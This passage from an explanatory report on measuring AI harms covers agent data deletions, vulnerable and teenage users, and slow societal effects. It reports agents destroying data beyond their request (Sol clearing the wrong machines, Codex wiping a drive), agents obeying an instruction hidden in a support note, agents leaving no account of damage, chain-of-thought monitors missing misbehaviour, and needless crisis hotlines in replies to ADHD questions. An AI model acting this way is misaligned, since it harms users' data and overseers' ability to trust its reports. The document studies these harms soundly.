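OpenAI's monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than Sol's, so Astra could have fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some misbehaviour. This matters less for deletions, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive actions from the commands alone. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

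Another model imitated the tools' responses, so no real files were at risk and the simulation measures what the agents tried to do. OpenAI also describes a case of real damage. An employee asked Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it forcibly cleared numbers 5, 6 and 7 instead. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on number 6 might be lost.

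### Irreversible and harmful are different things

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Of these, 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

This figure measures how often actions are irreversible, not how often they cause harm. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer, and most such emails are what the user wanted. If one in 100 of the irreversible calls was a mistake (an invented figure), that would be 80 calls, or 0.008% of the total. Reversible actions can also cause harm. The PocketOS deletion turned out to be reversible, but a company still lost its systems for 30 hours.

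Whether an action is irreversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it. Crane couldn't restore his database himself, but Railway could. Anthropic had Claude classify each call from its immediate context, which usually doesn't show whether anyone has a backup. Claude also can't reliably distinguish real work from tests, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Anthropic found that Claude tends to overestimate human involvement, so the 73% is probably too high.

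A better measure counts actions that are both irreversible and unwanted. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) measure "collateral", meaning irreversible effects outside the task's scope. Sending an invoice the user asked for wouldn't count, but changing somebody's password because of a stray email would. This measure leaves out some damage within the task. In one of their tests, a payment or other action returns an error that doesn't show whether it went through. An agent that tries again may pay twice, which is harmful even though the user asked for a payment.

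### Why some databases recover

Kaya and colleagues published the most detailed study of agents and databases in November 2026. They built an imaginary online shop and gave agents jobs such as cleaning up test data or freeing disk space. They ran 12,384 trials with six small models that anyone can download and a dozen database engines, the programs that store and retrieve data. One record in 50 was protected. The main outcome was whether any protected record was still missing or altered after the researchers tried the engine's own undo features.

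In the default setup, the share of trials with a permanent loss ranged from 0% with the engine Cassandra to 15% with MySQL and SQLite. The table shows five of the engines, with 432 trials in each setup. "Originals" leaves out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy.

| Engine | Lost at first | Lost for good | Originals lost for good | Originals lost for good, with restricted permissions |
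|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

Agents destroyed data about as often on Cassandra as on MySQL, but Cassandra, unlike MySQL, automatically saves a copy before it empties or removes a table. Anyone who counted only permanent losses would mistake this protection for careful behavior by the agents.

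Restricting the agents' permissions helped where it blocked the command causing the damage. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole database at once, and blocking those commands eliminated the loss of originals. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted agents could no longer remove whole tables but could still delete rows. When the engine blocked an attempt to empty or remove a table, they sometimes deleted its rows instead. A third to a half of the original losses there came from agents that obeyed an instruction hidden in a customer support note, which the restrictions did not prevent.

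Backups worked better in a separate experiment without any AI, in which a script made up to 21 different mistakes on each of four database engines. Without preparation, 17 of the mistakes permanently destroyed protected records on PostgreSQL. With the minimum backup that its developers recommend, none did, and the same was true of the other three engines. This was an easy test, though, because nobody had changed any data between the backup and the mistake.

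The 15% can't be used as a harm rate for real agents. Most of the tasks contained a hazard, and the models were much weaker than the ones companies pay for. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, only a backup copy was lost. Most of these came from a task with instructions to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on the list. The Valkey figure is largely due to the researchers putting the live data where every connection starts, and more might have been recovered in MySQL if they hadn't cleared its log of changes before each trial.

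The trials were also not all independent. Each engine had only 36 versions of the tasks, each of four models ran every version three times, and the repeats nearly always ended the same way. If the 432 MySQL trials were independent, the 95% interval for permanent loss would be 12% to 19%. Allowing for the repetition, it is 7% to 25%. The choice of model mattered about as much as the engine, with losses ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across models.

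### Per call, per task, per hour or per user

Calculating a harm rate for deletions requires a unit of exposure. Suppose agents A and B each wrongly delete data twice over 10,000 tasks. Agent A makes 20 tool calls and takes half an hour per task, while agent B makes 200 calls and takes ten minutes. Agent A has 100 users and agent B has 1,000.

| Deletions per | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Million tool calls | 10 | 1 |
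| 10,000 tasks | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 users | 20 | 2 |

B is ten times safer than A, equally safe or three times as dangerous, depending on the unit. Tool calls are the worst unit for comparing agents, because a developer could halve the rate by splitting every step into two. Counting per hour makes an agent look more dangerous if it works quickly. Tasks are usually the best unit if they are similar in size, because a task is what the user wanted done.

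Hours and users are still useful for planning. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or about 1,040 hours a year. If an agent destroyed important data once in 100,000 hours (again an invented figure), each user would have about a 1% chance of losing data in a year, and a company with 100 such users could expect about one loss a year.

As with miles, the exposure should include only work in which the agent could have done the damage. If an agent wiped five home directories in ten million tasks, the overall rate would be 0.5 per million. If all five wipes happened in the one million tasks that ran with full access, the rate for people who use that setting would be 5 per million.

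### Would a person have done better?

People delete production databases too. Kaya and colleagues didn't study human operators, and the incident reports don't show how often engineers make the same mistake.

A fair baseline would be engineers doing the same tasks with the same permissions and the same chance to undo a mistake. The PocketOS case shows why the last condition matters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* mentions Railway's 48-hour delayed-delete policy. Railway (2026) explains that this policy already protected people who deleted data through its website, but the API, which the agent used, deleted everything immediately. Railway has since given both the same delay. An engineer who made the same mistake on the website could have reversed it, so comparing that engineer with the agent would partly measure the difference between the website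 and the API. The right comparison is with an engineer whose script used the old API, though an engineer might not have gone looking for someone else's token.

The baseline also depends on who would have done the job instead of the agent. That might be a database specialist at a large company, or whoever was free at a small one. Someone who can't program might have had no database at all.

Researchers could compare how often engineers and agents destroy data by having both work on copies of a company's systems. If engineers destroyed data once in 10,000 tasks, an agent would have to complete 30,000 tasks without destroying any before researchers could conclude, by the rule of three, that its rate was lower.

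### A rule for counting

Anyone counting destructive actions could record three numbers:

- **Attempted:** the agent issues a command that would delete or overwrite data its user wanted to keep, whether or not the command works.
- **Completed:** the command takes effect, and the data is gone from where people normally use it.
- **Unrecovered:** some of the data is still missing 30 days later, after the user and any provider have tried to restore it.

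Unrecovered losses are a subset of completed ones, which are a subset of attempts. The words "wanted to keep" exclude the many deletions that are part of the job. Kaya and colleagues instead counted every command that deletes or changes data as an attempt, so they recorded an attempt in 90% of trials on a task that asked for a deletion.

A mistake by one agent on one owner's data counts as one incident, however many files or backups it destroys, so a bug that hits ten users counts as ten. Incidents count regardless of fault, as in Waymo's crash comparisons, so Grigorev's case counts even though his laptop setup was partly to blame. The evidence should come from logs because agents don't reliably report the damage they do. In at least 20% of the trials in which Kaya and colleagues' agents did damage, the agent left no usable account of it.

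Under this rule, the PocketOS incident counts as one attempted deletion, one completed deletion and no unrecovered deletions. The lost backups don't count as a second deletion because the same request deleted them. Someone counting after 24 hours would have recorded an unrecovered deletion, which is why the counting date should be fixed in advance. Having no unrecovered deletions doesn't mean nobody was harmed, so the record should include the 30-hour outage. It should also say that the data came back from Railway's disaster backups, since a customer who couldn't get the chief executive's attention might have waited much longer.

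| Case | Attempted | Completed | Unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI's virtual machines, 2026 | 1 | 1 | Unknown |
| A student's laptop | 1 | 1 | Probably 1 |

The last case comes from a post on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. A student asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project, and it started deleting the whole drive. It deleted about 700 gigabytes, covering years of files, and the student had no hosting company to ask for help. When the student wrote the post, they were using file-recovery software and waiting for an external drive to arrive.

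## Measuring harm that falls on a few vulnerable users

An agent can delete almost anyone's files, but other harms fall mainly on a few people, such as someone losing touch with reality or a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night. These users send such a small share of all messages that the overall harm rate can fall while harm to them increases.

### How many users show signs of distress

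OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best-known figures. It estimates how many users show signs of three problems in a given week. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Platformer used at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
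| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the total could be between 1.2 million and about 3 million people. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. If the shares stayed the same, the three groups would grow to 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million. But the shares date from October 2025, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

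These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. The 0.15% with signs of suicidal planning would be the same whether ChatGPT helped all of them or none. That figure also includes some false positives, which OpenAI accepts to catch more real cases.

A weekly share also doesn't show whether the same people are affected every week. If they are, 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning over a year. If they are different people each week, the total is 52 times as high, or about 62 million, but each person has far less exposure. A company should therefore publish monthly and yearly shares as well.

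Experts don't always agree on what makes a good reply to these users. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they called half the replies undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they called only a fifth undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. This much disagreement matters more for deciding whether a model has reached 91% or 95% than for detecting a large improvement, such as the 39% to 52% fall in undesired replies the experts found between GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5.

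### A better average that hides a worse result

In an invented example, a million people each have 40 conversations a month with a chatbot, and one person in a thousand is vulnerable. An update makes the share of conversations with a dangerous reply five times as high for the vulnerable group, but halves it for everyone else.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations, other users | 0.1% | 0.05% |
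| Dangerous conversations, vulnerable users | 1% | 5% |
| Dangerous conversations, all users | 0.101% | 0.055% |
| People with at least one in a month | 39,500 | 20,700 |
| People with three or more in a month | 17 | 325 |

The overall rate falls by 46%, and the number of people who get at least one dangerous reply in a month falls by 48%. A developer who looked only at these two figures would release the update. Even if vulnerable users had five times as many conversations as everyone else, the overall rate would fall by more than a quarter.

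The rate within the vulnerable group shows the problem immediately, but calculating it requires knowing who belongs to the group. The last row avoids this requirement by counting dangerous conversations per user. The number of users with three or more rises from 17 to 325 because nearly all of the repeated exposure is in the vulnerable group. Over a month, the chance that a vulnerable user has at least one dangerous conversation rises from 33% to 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. The last two rows assume that conversations are independent.

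### Results by length of conversation

Someone in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, so a test of single replies can miss the conversations that matter most. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, posed as teenagers to test leading chatbots and found that the chatbots missed warning signs spread over a conversation. In *Fundamentally Unsafe*, Harrison Dupré quotes the nonprofit's finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

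A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen to be difficult. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI's chart covers conversations in which the user asks for self-harm or suicide instructions, and such requests are easier to recognise than symptoms that build up gradually.

OpenAI now also tests its models on simulated users who react to each reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol followed its policies in 90.1% of replies in the self-harm conversations, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with ten would be

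1 − 0.967¹⁰ ≈ 29% for the old model, and
1 − 0.901¹⁰ ≈ 65% for the new one.

Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. OpenAI also made the test hard on purpose, and it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users. That last result is reassuring only if the trial was very large. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, a million ordinary messages would include about 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts. If bad replies to those messages doubled from 1% to 2%, the count would rise from five to ten, which could easily be chance.

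### What heavy use does to people

In a randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text at first, but the advantage shrank among those who used it most. In every group, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less.

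The trial can't show that the extra time caused this, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and not how long people used it. People who were already lonely may have talked to it more. Giving a random half of heavy users a daily limit would better test whether heavy use makes people lonelier.

A companion analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations found that a few users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A random sample of conversations would therefore include many from these users, but a random sample of users might include none of them.

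### Teenagers and the 15-minute average

Teenagers are the vulnerable group with the most new evidence. A Pew survey found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots, and 16% use them several times a day or almost constantly, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for people under 18. It applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

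OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use followed in October. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A few could still be using it very heavily. If 2% of teenagers used it for three hours every day, they would contribute 3.6 minutes to the average, or about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on it. If most of that 2% did so only once, the figure would be much less worrying. The distribution of hours per user over a month would distinguish these two cases.

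OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or left within five minutes. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have left anyway. The figure also excludes long sessions in which no reminder appeared. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), the reminders are meant to come after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published the same day as OpenAI's report, describes three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts, spread over several chats, in which no reminder appeared. The testers saw only two reminders, both in single chats with more than 150 messages.

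The August model was the first for which OpenAI published separate tests for users under 18. These are the shares of replies that met its standards for teenagers:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

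OpenAI measured these failure rates on hard cases, so they don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. But the model still fails almost one in five of the eating-disorder cases, which an overall score for teenagers would hide. OpenAI also says that no differences were statistically significant, which is confusing because a 17-point gap would then imply a test with only about 50 cases, unless OpenAI meant just the smaller differences.

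### What outsiders found

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of the teen version and half after. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its mental-health prompts called for a crisis hotline, a named kind of professional or some other medical resource. The share of replies that offered at least one of these hardly changed, falling from 77% to 74%. The share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the results for individual topics varied much more:

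| Topic | Named a hotline before | Named a hotline after |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The improvement for drug users does not help a depressed teenager. The share of replies that suggested talking to a trusted adult did rise from 87% to 94%, and the reviewers judged much of the advice clinically sound.

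The teen version may not have caused the decline. Common Sense Media acknowledges that changes to the model could explain some of it, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, after most of the first round of tests and before the second. Common Sense Media also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed, so there is no newer agreement figure to compare with OpenAI's 71% to 77%.

Its most worrying finding is that no parent got an alert when testers used more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked to parents' accounts, to explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of these had been linked for longer. The only four alerts were for accounts that testers had used for weeks. One came three hours after the first crisis message and another came three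 days after.

Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager's first request for help would not trigger an alert. However, the accounts with alerts also seem to have been paid, while the new accounts were free, so the difference could be due to either account history or payment. Running the same conversations on new paid accounts would help separate the two.

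The assessment rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the overall rating isn't an average, because strengths elsewhere could then offset failures that might kill someone. A severe harm that happens often enough determines the rating by itself. This avoids the problem in the invented example, but it makes the rating depend heavily on judgements of severity and likelihood. (The institute that does the testing gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates.)

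### Privacy and the cost to everyone else

To measure a harm rate among vulnerable users, a company has to find them, which means inferring from private conversations that someone is psychotic, suicidal or 13 years old. OpenAI's age prediction uses the topics people discuss and the times of day they are active. It can miss teenagers. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version in a week of testing. If OpenAI counts only accounts it has identified as belonging to teenagers, its 15-minute average leaves out those who lied about their age without being detected, and they may well be heavier users.

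Human review is even more intrusive, and it is hard to do at scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

Alerts can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. One teenager invented by the testers had an abusive father and warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. OpenAI limits what its alerts reveal, but in a case like hers any alert could be dangerous. Teenagers may also stop confiding in the chatbot if they know a parent could hear about a conversation, and the measured rate of crises would then fall without anyone being safer.

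Safeguards for vulnerable users can also burden people who don't need them. Adults whom OpenAI wrongly classifies as teenagers have to prove their age to an outside company to get the ordinary version back. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that didn't need one. An unnecessary hotline number takes only a few seconds to read, but someone who sees it under every answer may stop noticing it. It makes sense to show a hotline on fairly weak evidence of danger and to require much stronger evidence before contacting a parent. Each safeguard therefore needs two error rates, one for how often it misses people in danger and one for how often it bothers people who aren't.

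A company can learn a lot without labelling anyone as vulnerable. It can publish how many users had one, three or ten dangerous conversations in a month, and how failure rates change with the length of a conversation. To measure rates within a vulnerable group, it could ask volunteers to fill in a mental-health questionnaire and let researchers link the answers to their chats. A random sample of 100,000 users would include only about 100 people from a group that makes up one in a thousand users. Recruiting through clinics would therefore be far cheaper, but it would miss people who have told only the chatbot about their problems.

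## Measuring harms that no single conversation shows

A student asks a chatbot to do her maths homework every evening for a year. Every answer is correct, so a grader that checked all her conversations would flag none of them, and the chatbot's behaviour rate would be zero. In June she fails the exam. If she would otherwise have done the homework herself, the chatbot has probably harmed her.

### Slow, late or spread across many people

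Checking conversations one at a time can miss a harm that builds up slowly. A doctor whose software points out abnormalities may gradually stop looking so hard for them herself. Her skill might decline noticeably over a few hundred days of using the software, even though no single day makes a noticeable difference.

Harm can also appear long after the conversation. Students learn a method partly by struggling with it, and a chatbot that does the homework removes the struggle. The student doesn't notice what she hasn't learned until she has to work alone, which may be months later.

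Other harms, such as opinions or writing becoming more uniform, exist only across many people. People who ask the same model what to think tend to get similar answers. Each answer may be good, but groups often judge well because their members make different mistakes, which cancel out.

In an invented example, 100 people estimate the cost of a new bridge, and each is typically wrong by 10%. If their errors are independent, their average estimate is typically wrong by only 1%. Then they all consult the same chatbot. Each person's typical error falls to 8%, but the errors now have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a source. The typical error of the average is

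8% × √(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 5.7%

Every person's estimate has become more accurate, yet the group's estimate is almost six times as far off as it was before. Someone who read the 100 conversations one at a time would see only improvements.

### 100,000 cases that a trial could miss

Small effects on individuals can add up to a lot of harm. If a chatbot raises its users' yearly risk of depression from 1.0% to 1.1% (invented figures), 100 million users will have 100,000 extra cases a year.

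A randomised trial could detect the increase, but only if it were huge. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Filling in the numbers gives

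n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0109) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 163,000

Researchers would have to follow 326,000 people for a year and expect about 1,630 cases in one group and 1,793 in the other. The ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 participants. If they were split into two groups and followed for a year, each group would have about five cases, whether or not the chatbot did any harm.

The number of people a study needs grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. Researchers have therefore learned most about outcomes that are common and change a lot, such as test scores.

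### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The AI that helps them isn't general-purpose, since it only marks possible growths on the video. But the doctors do the same task hundreds of times, with and without help, and record what they find.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. No single colonoscopy could have revealed the fall, because doctors find no adenoma in most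 of them.

The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill this way. The Polish study wasn't randomised, so patients may have differed between the two periods. If doctors used the AI for the patients they were most worried about, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

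| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly from before AI to after. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher after AI. That range narrowly excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate (31% lower odds), but not a fall half that size. The inexperienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. However, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that time alone made a difference.

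The trial was also too small to give reliable results for each group separately. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. By the formula above, detecting that rise takes about 1,370 per phase, so the planned number is enough only if the two groups are combined. At the planned size, an analysis of either group alone had roughly an even chance of detecting the rise.

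The two results may also differ because the Polish doctors still had AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had none. Doctors who expect to have the software back soon may pay less attention when working without it.

### Better homework, worse exams

Thousands of researchers have written about AI in education, but few of their papers can show cause and effect. A Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues draws on a collection of 1,686 papers, of which 52 met its standard for strong causal evidence. Of the 868 papers in the latest batch, 201 described experiments or similar designs. Researchers read 97 of those, and 32 met the standard. A language model did the first screening, so it may have discarded some good studies.

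Most of the 52 are randomised trials, and their results depend a lot on what students use AI for. When Brazilian undergraduates had AI to help with a presentation, they finished faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Canadian beginners who had AI write whole programs did well on the coding task but showed little understanding of the code. But American college students who used chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI.

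On average, explanations probably help students and finished answers probably harm them. In one of the American studies, students who had the chatbot draft their essays lost their advantage when they later wrote without it. But students in that study chose how to use the chatbot, so those who had it draft their essays may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

The follow-ups are also short. Where American students kept their gains, researchers tested them between three days and a week later. None of the 52 studies shows how learning changes over several years, which is what parents and schools most need to know.

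Students' opinions are a poor substitute for testing them later. In several trials, students found studying with AI easier or more pleasant but learned no more. AI may also affect students who don't use it. In one study, giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence, an effect that could not be found by reading the students' chats.

### Handing over decisions

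People can also come to rely on a chatbot for their beliefs, moral judgements and personal decisions. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Anthropic researchers, looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the rate was higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Examples include Claude agreeing that someone is a victim of persecution, passing definitive moral judgement on people it knows only from the user's account, and writing entire personal messages that users appear to send unchanged.

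A risk of one in 1,000 conversations adds up for a regular user. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 520 a year. If every conversation had that risk, the chance of at least one severe case in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 41%. The real chance is probably much lower for most people, because cases are more common in personal conversations and presumably cluster among certain users.

A measure of potential harm identifies hazards, not harm that has already happened. A husband who asks Claude to write one difficult apology may only want help with the wording. If he has Claude write every serious message to his wife for a year, he may lose the ability or the confidence to do it himself. Any one of those conversations could look the same as the single apology, so researchers would have to follow him over time and ask how he makes decisions.

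Interactions with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time. That could reflect changes in Claude, in its users or in what they talk about, and separating these causes would require stratifying the data, as with error rates. Users also gave higher approval ratings to interactions where this potential was greater, so a company that treated high ratings as evidence of safety could make the problem worse.

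### Are young people losing jobs to AI?

A graduate turned down for a job because of AI may never have used a chatbot, and she probably won't learn why she was rejected. Researchers can look for this harm only in employment figures, and studies from the US, France and Canada seem to reach different conclusions.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by 11%, while the number in the other three rose by 10%. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three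 (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

A 19% gap can arise even if no young people lose their jobs. If there are 1,000 young people in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 100 of them end up in the second group instead of the first, the totals become 900 and 1,100, a gap of 18% with everyone still working. In the real data, total employment in this age group fell by about 2% while it grew in every older group, so young workers did fall behind, but by much less than 19%.

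In *Generative AI*, written for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues counted new permanent contracts instead of people in work. Hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Yet companies that used AI intensively had about as many employees in total as other companies.

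Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (January 2026) found that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release, regardless of exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

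| Country | Who | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Ages 22 to 25 | People employed in more and less exposed jobs | 19% gap |
| France | Ages 21 to 29 | New permanent contracts in the most and least exposed jobs | Down 28% and 7.5% |
| France | All employees | Total staff at companies with intensive AI use and at others | No significant difference |
| Canada | All workers | People employed in more and less exposed jobs | General growth in both |
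| Canada | Young people | Hiring in more and less exposed jobs | Declines in both |

Much of the disagreement disappears once hires, staff numbers and age groups are considered separately. In France, young people also left exposed jobs less often, with contract endings down 23%. With 28% fewer hires and 23% fewer departures, a company with 100 young employees that used to hire 20 and lose 20 each year would hire 14.4 and lose 15.4, so its young staff would shrink by only one person a year. Someone looking for a first job would still find over a quarter fewer openings. In the American study, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% across all ages, which fits the first Canadian study.

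The dispute is about how much of the fall in youth hiring AI caused. A decline in less exposed jobs, as in Canada, suggests that AI isn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule out an additional effect from AI. Le Monde Informatique puts the French decline in exposed jobs at about 75,000 hires a year. If that figure represents the full 28% decline, about 55,000 remain after allowing for the 7.5% fall elsewhere.

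Even the remaining gap may not be due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, and describe several problems with a causal reading:

- **Earlier trends:** Relative to the least exposed jobs, youth employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020. About 13 of those points only reversed a pandemic boom.
- **Education:** The most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 points worse than the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points worse after the researchers adjusted for how many workers have degrees. The adjustment may remove a rival explanation, such as disrupted schooling, or part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what people learn at university.
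- **The sample:** From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in a large census survey, where it could have been zero.

The American decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, not in those where they use it as an aid. This suggests that AI contributed, since higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. *You're (not) Hired* also finds a drop in US government records: employment of workers in their early twenties fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. But hiring there dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it.

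Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, tested for such coincidences in Norway by pretending that AI had arrived earlier. For most age groups, the false date produced larger estimated effects than the real one, so older trends probably explain at least part of the decline. Their estimates for young workers were small and not statistically significant. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, but it measured this from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

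There is good evidence that fewer young people in the United States and France are getting jobs that AI can do, but only weak evidence about how much of this decline AI caused.

### Following people, schools and whole populations

The best way to measure slow harms to individuals is a cohort study, which follows the same people for years. Researchers could test students without AI every spring and record how they use it between tests. Comparing each student's later scores with their first removes many differences between students, but not all. Students who are already losing interest in school may be more likely to start using chatbots for homework, and those who do worst may stop taking the tests.

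Schools, hospitals and companies adopt AI at different times, so researchers can also compare places as they would for a safeguard released region by region. With slow harms, they have to be careful about which places they use for comparison. Suppose AI lowers a school's average score by two points every year after it arrives:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
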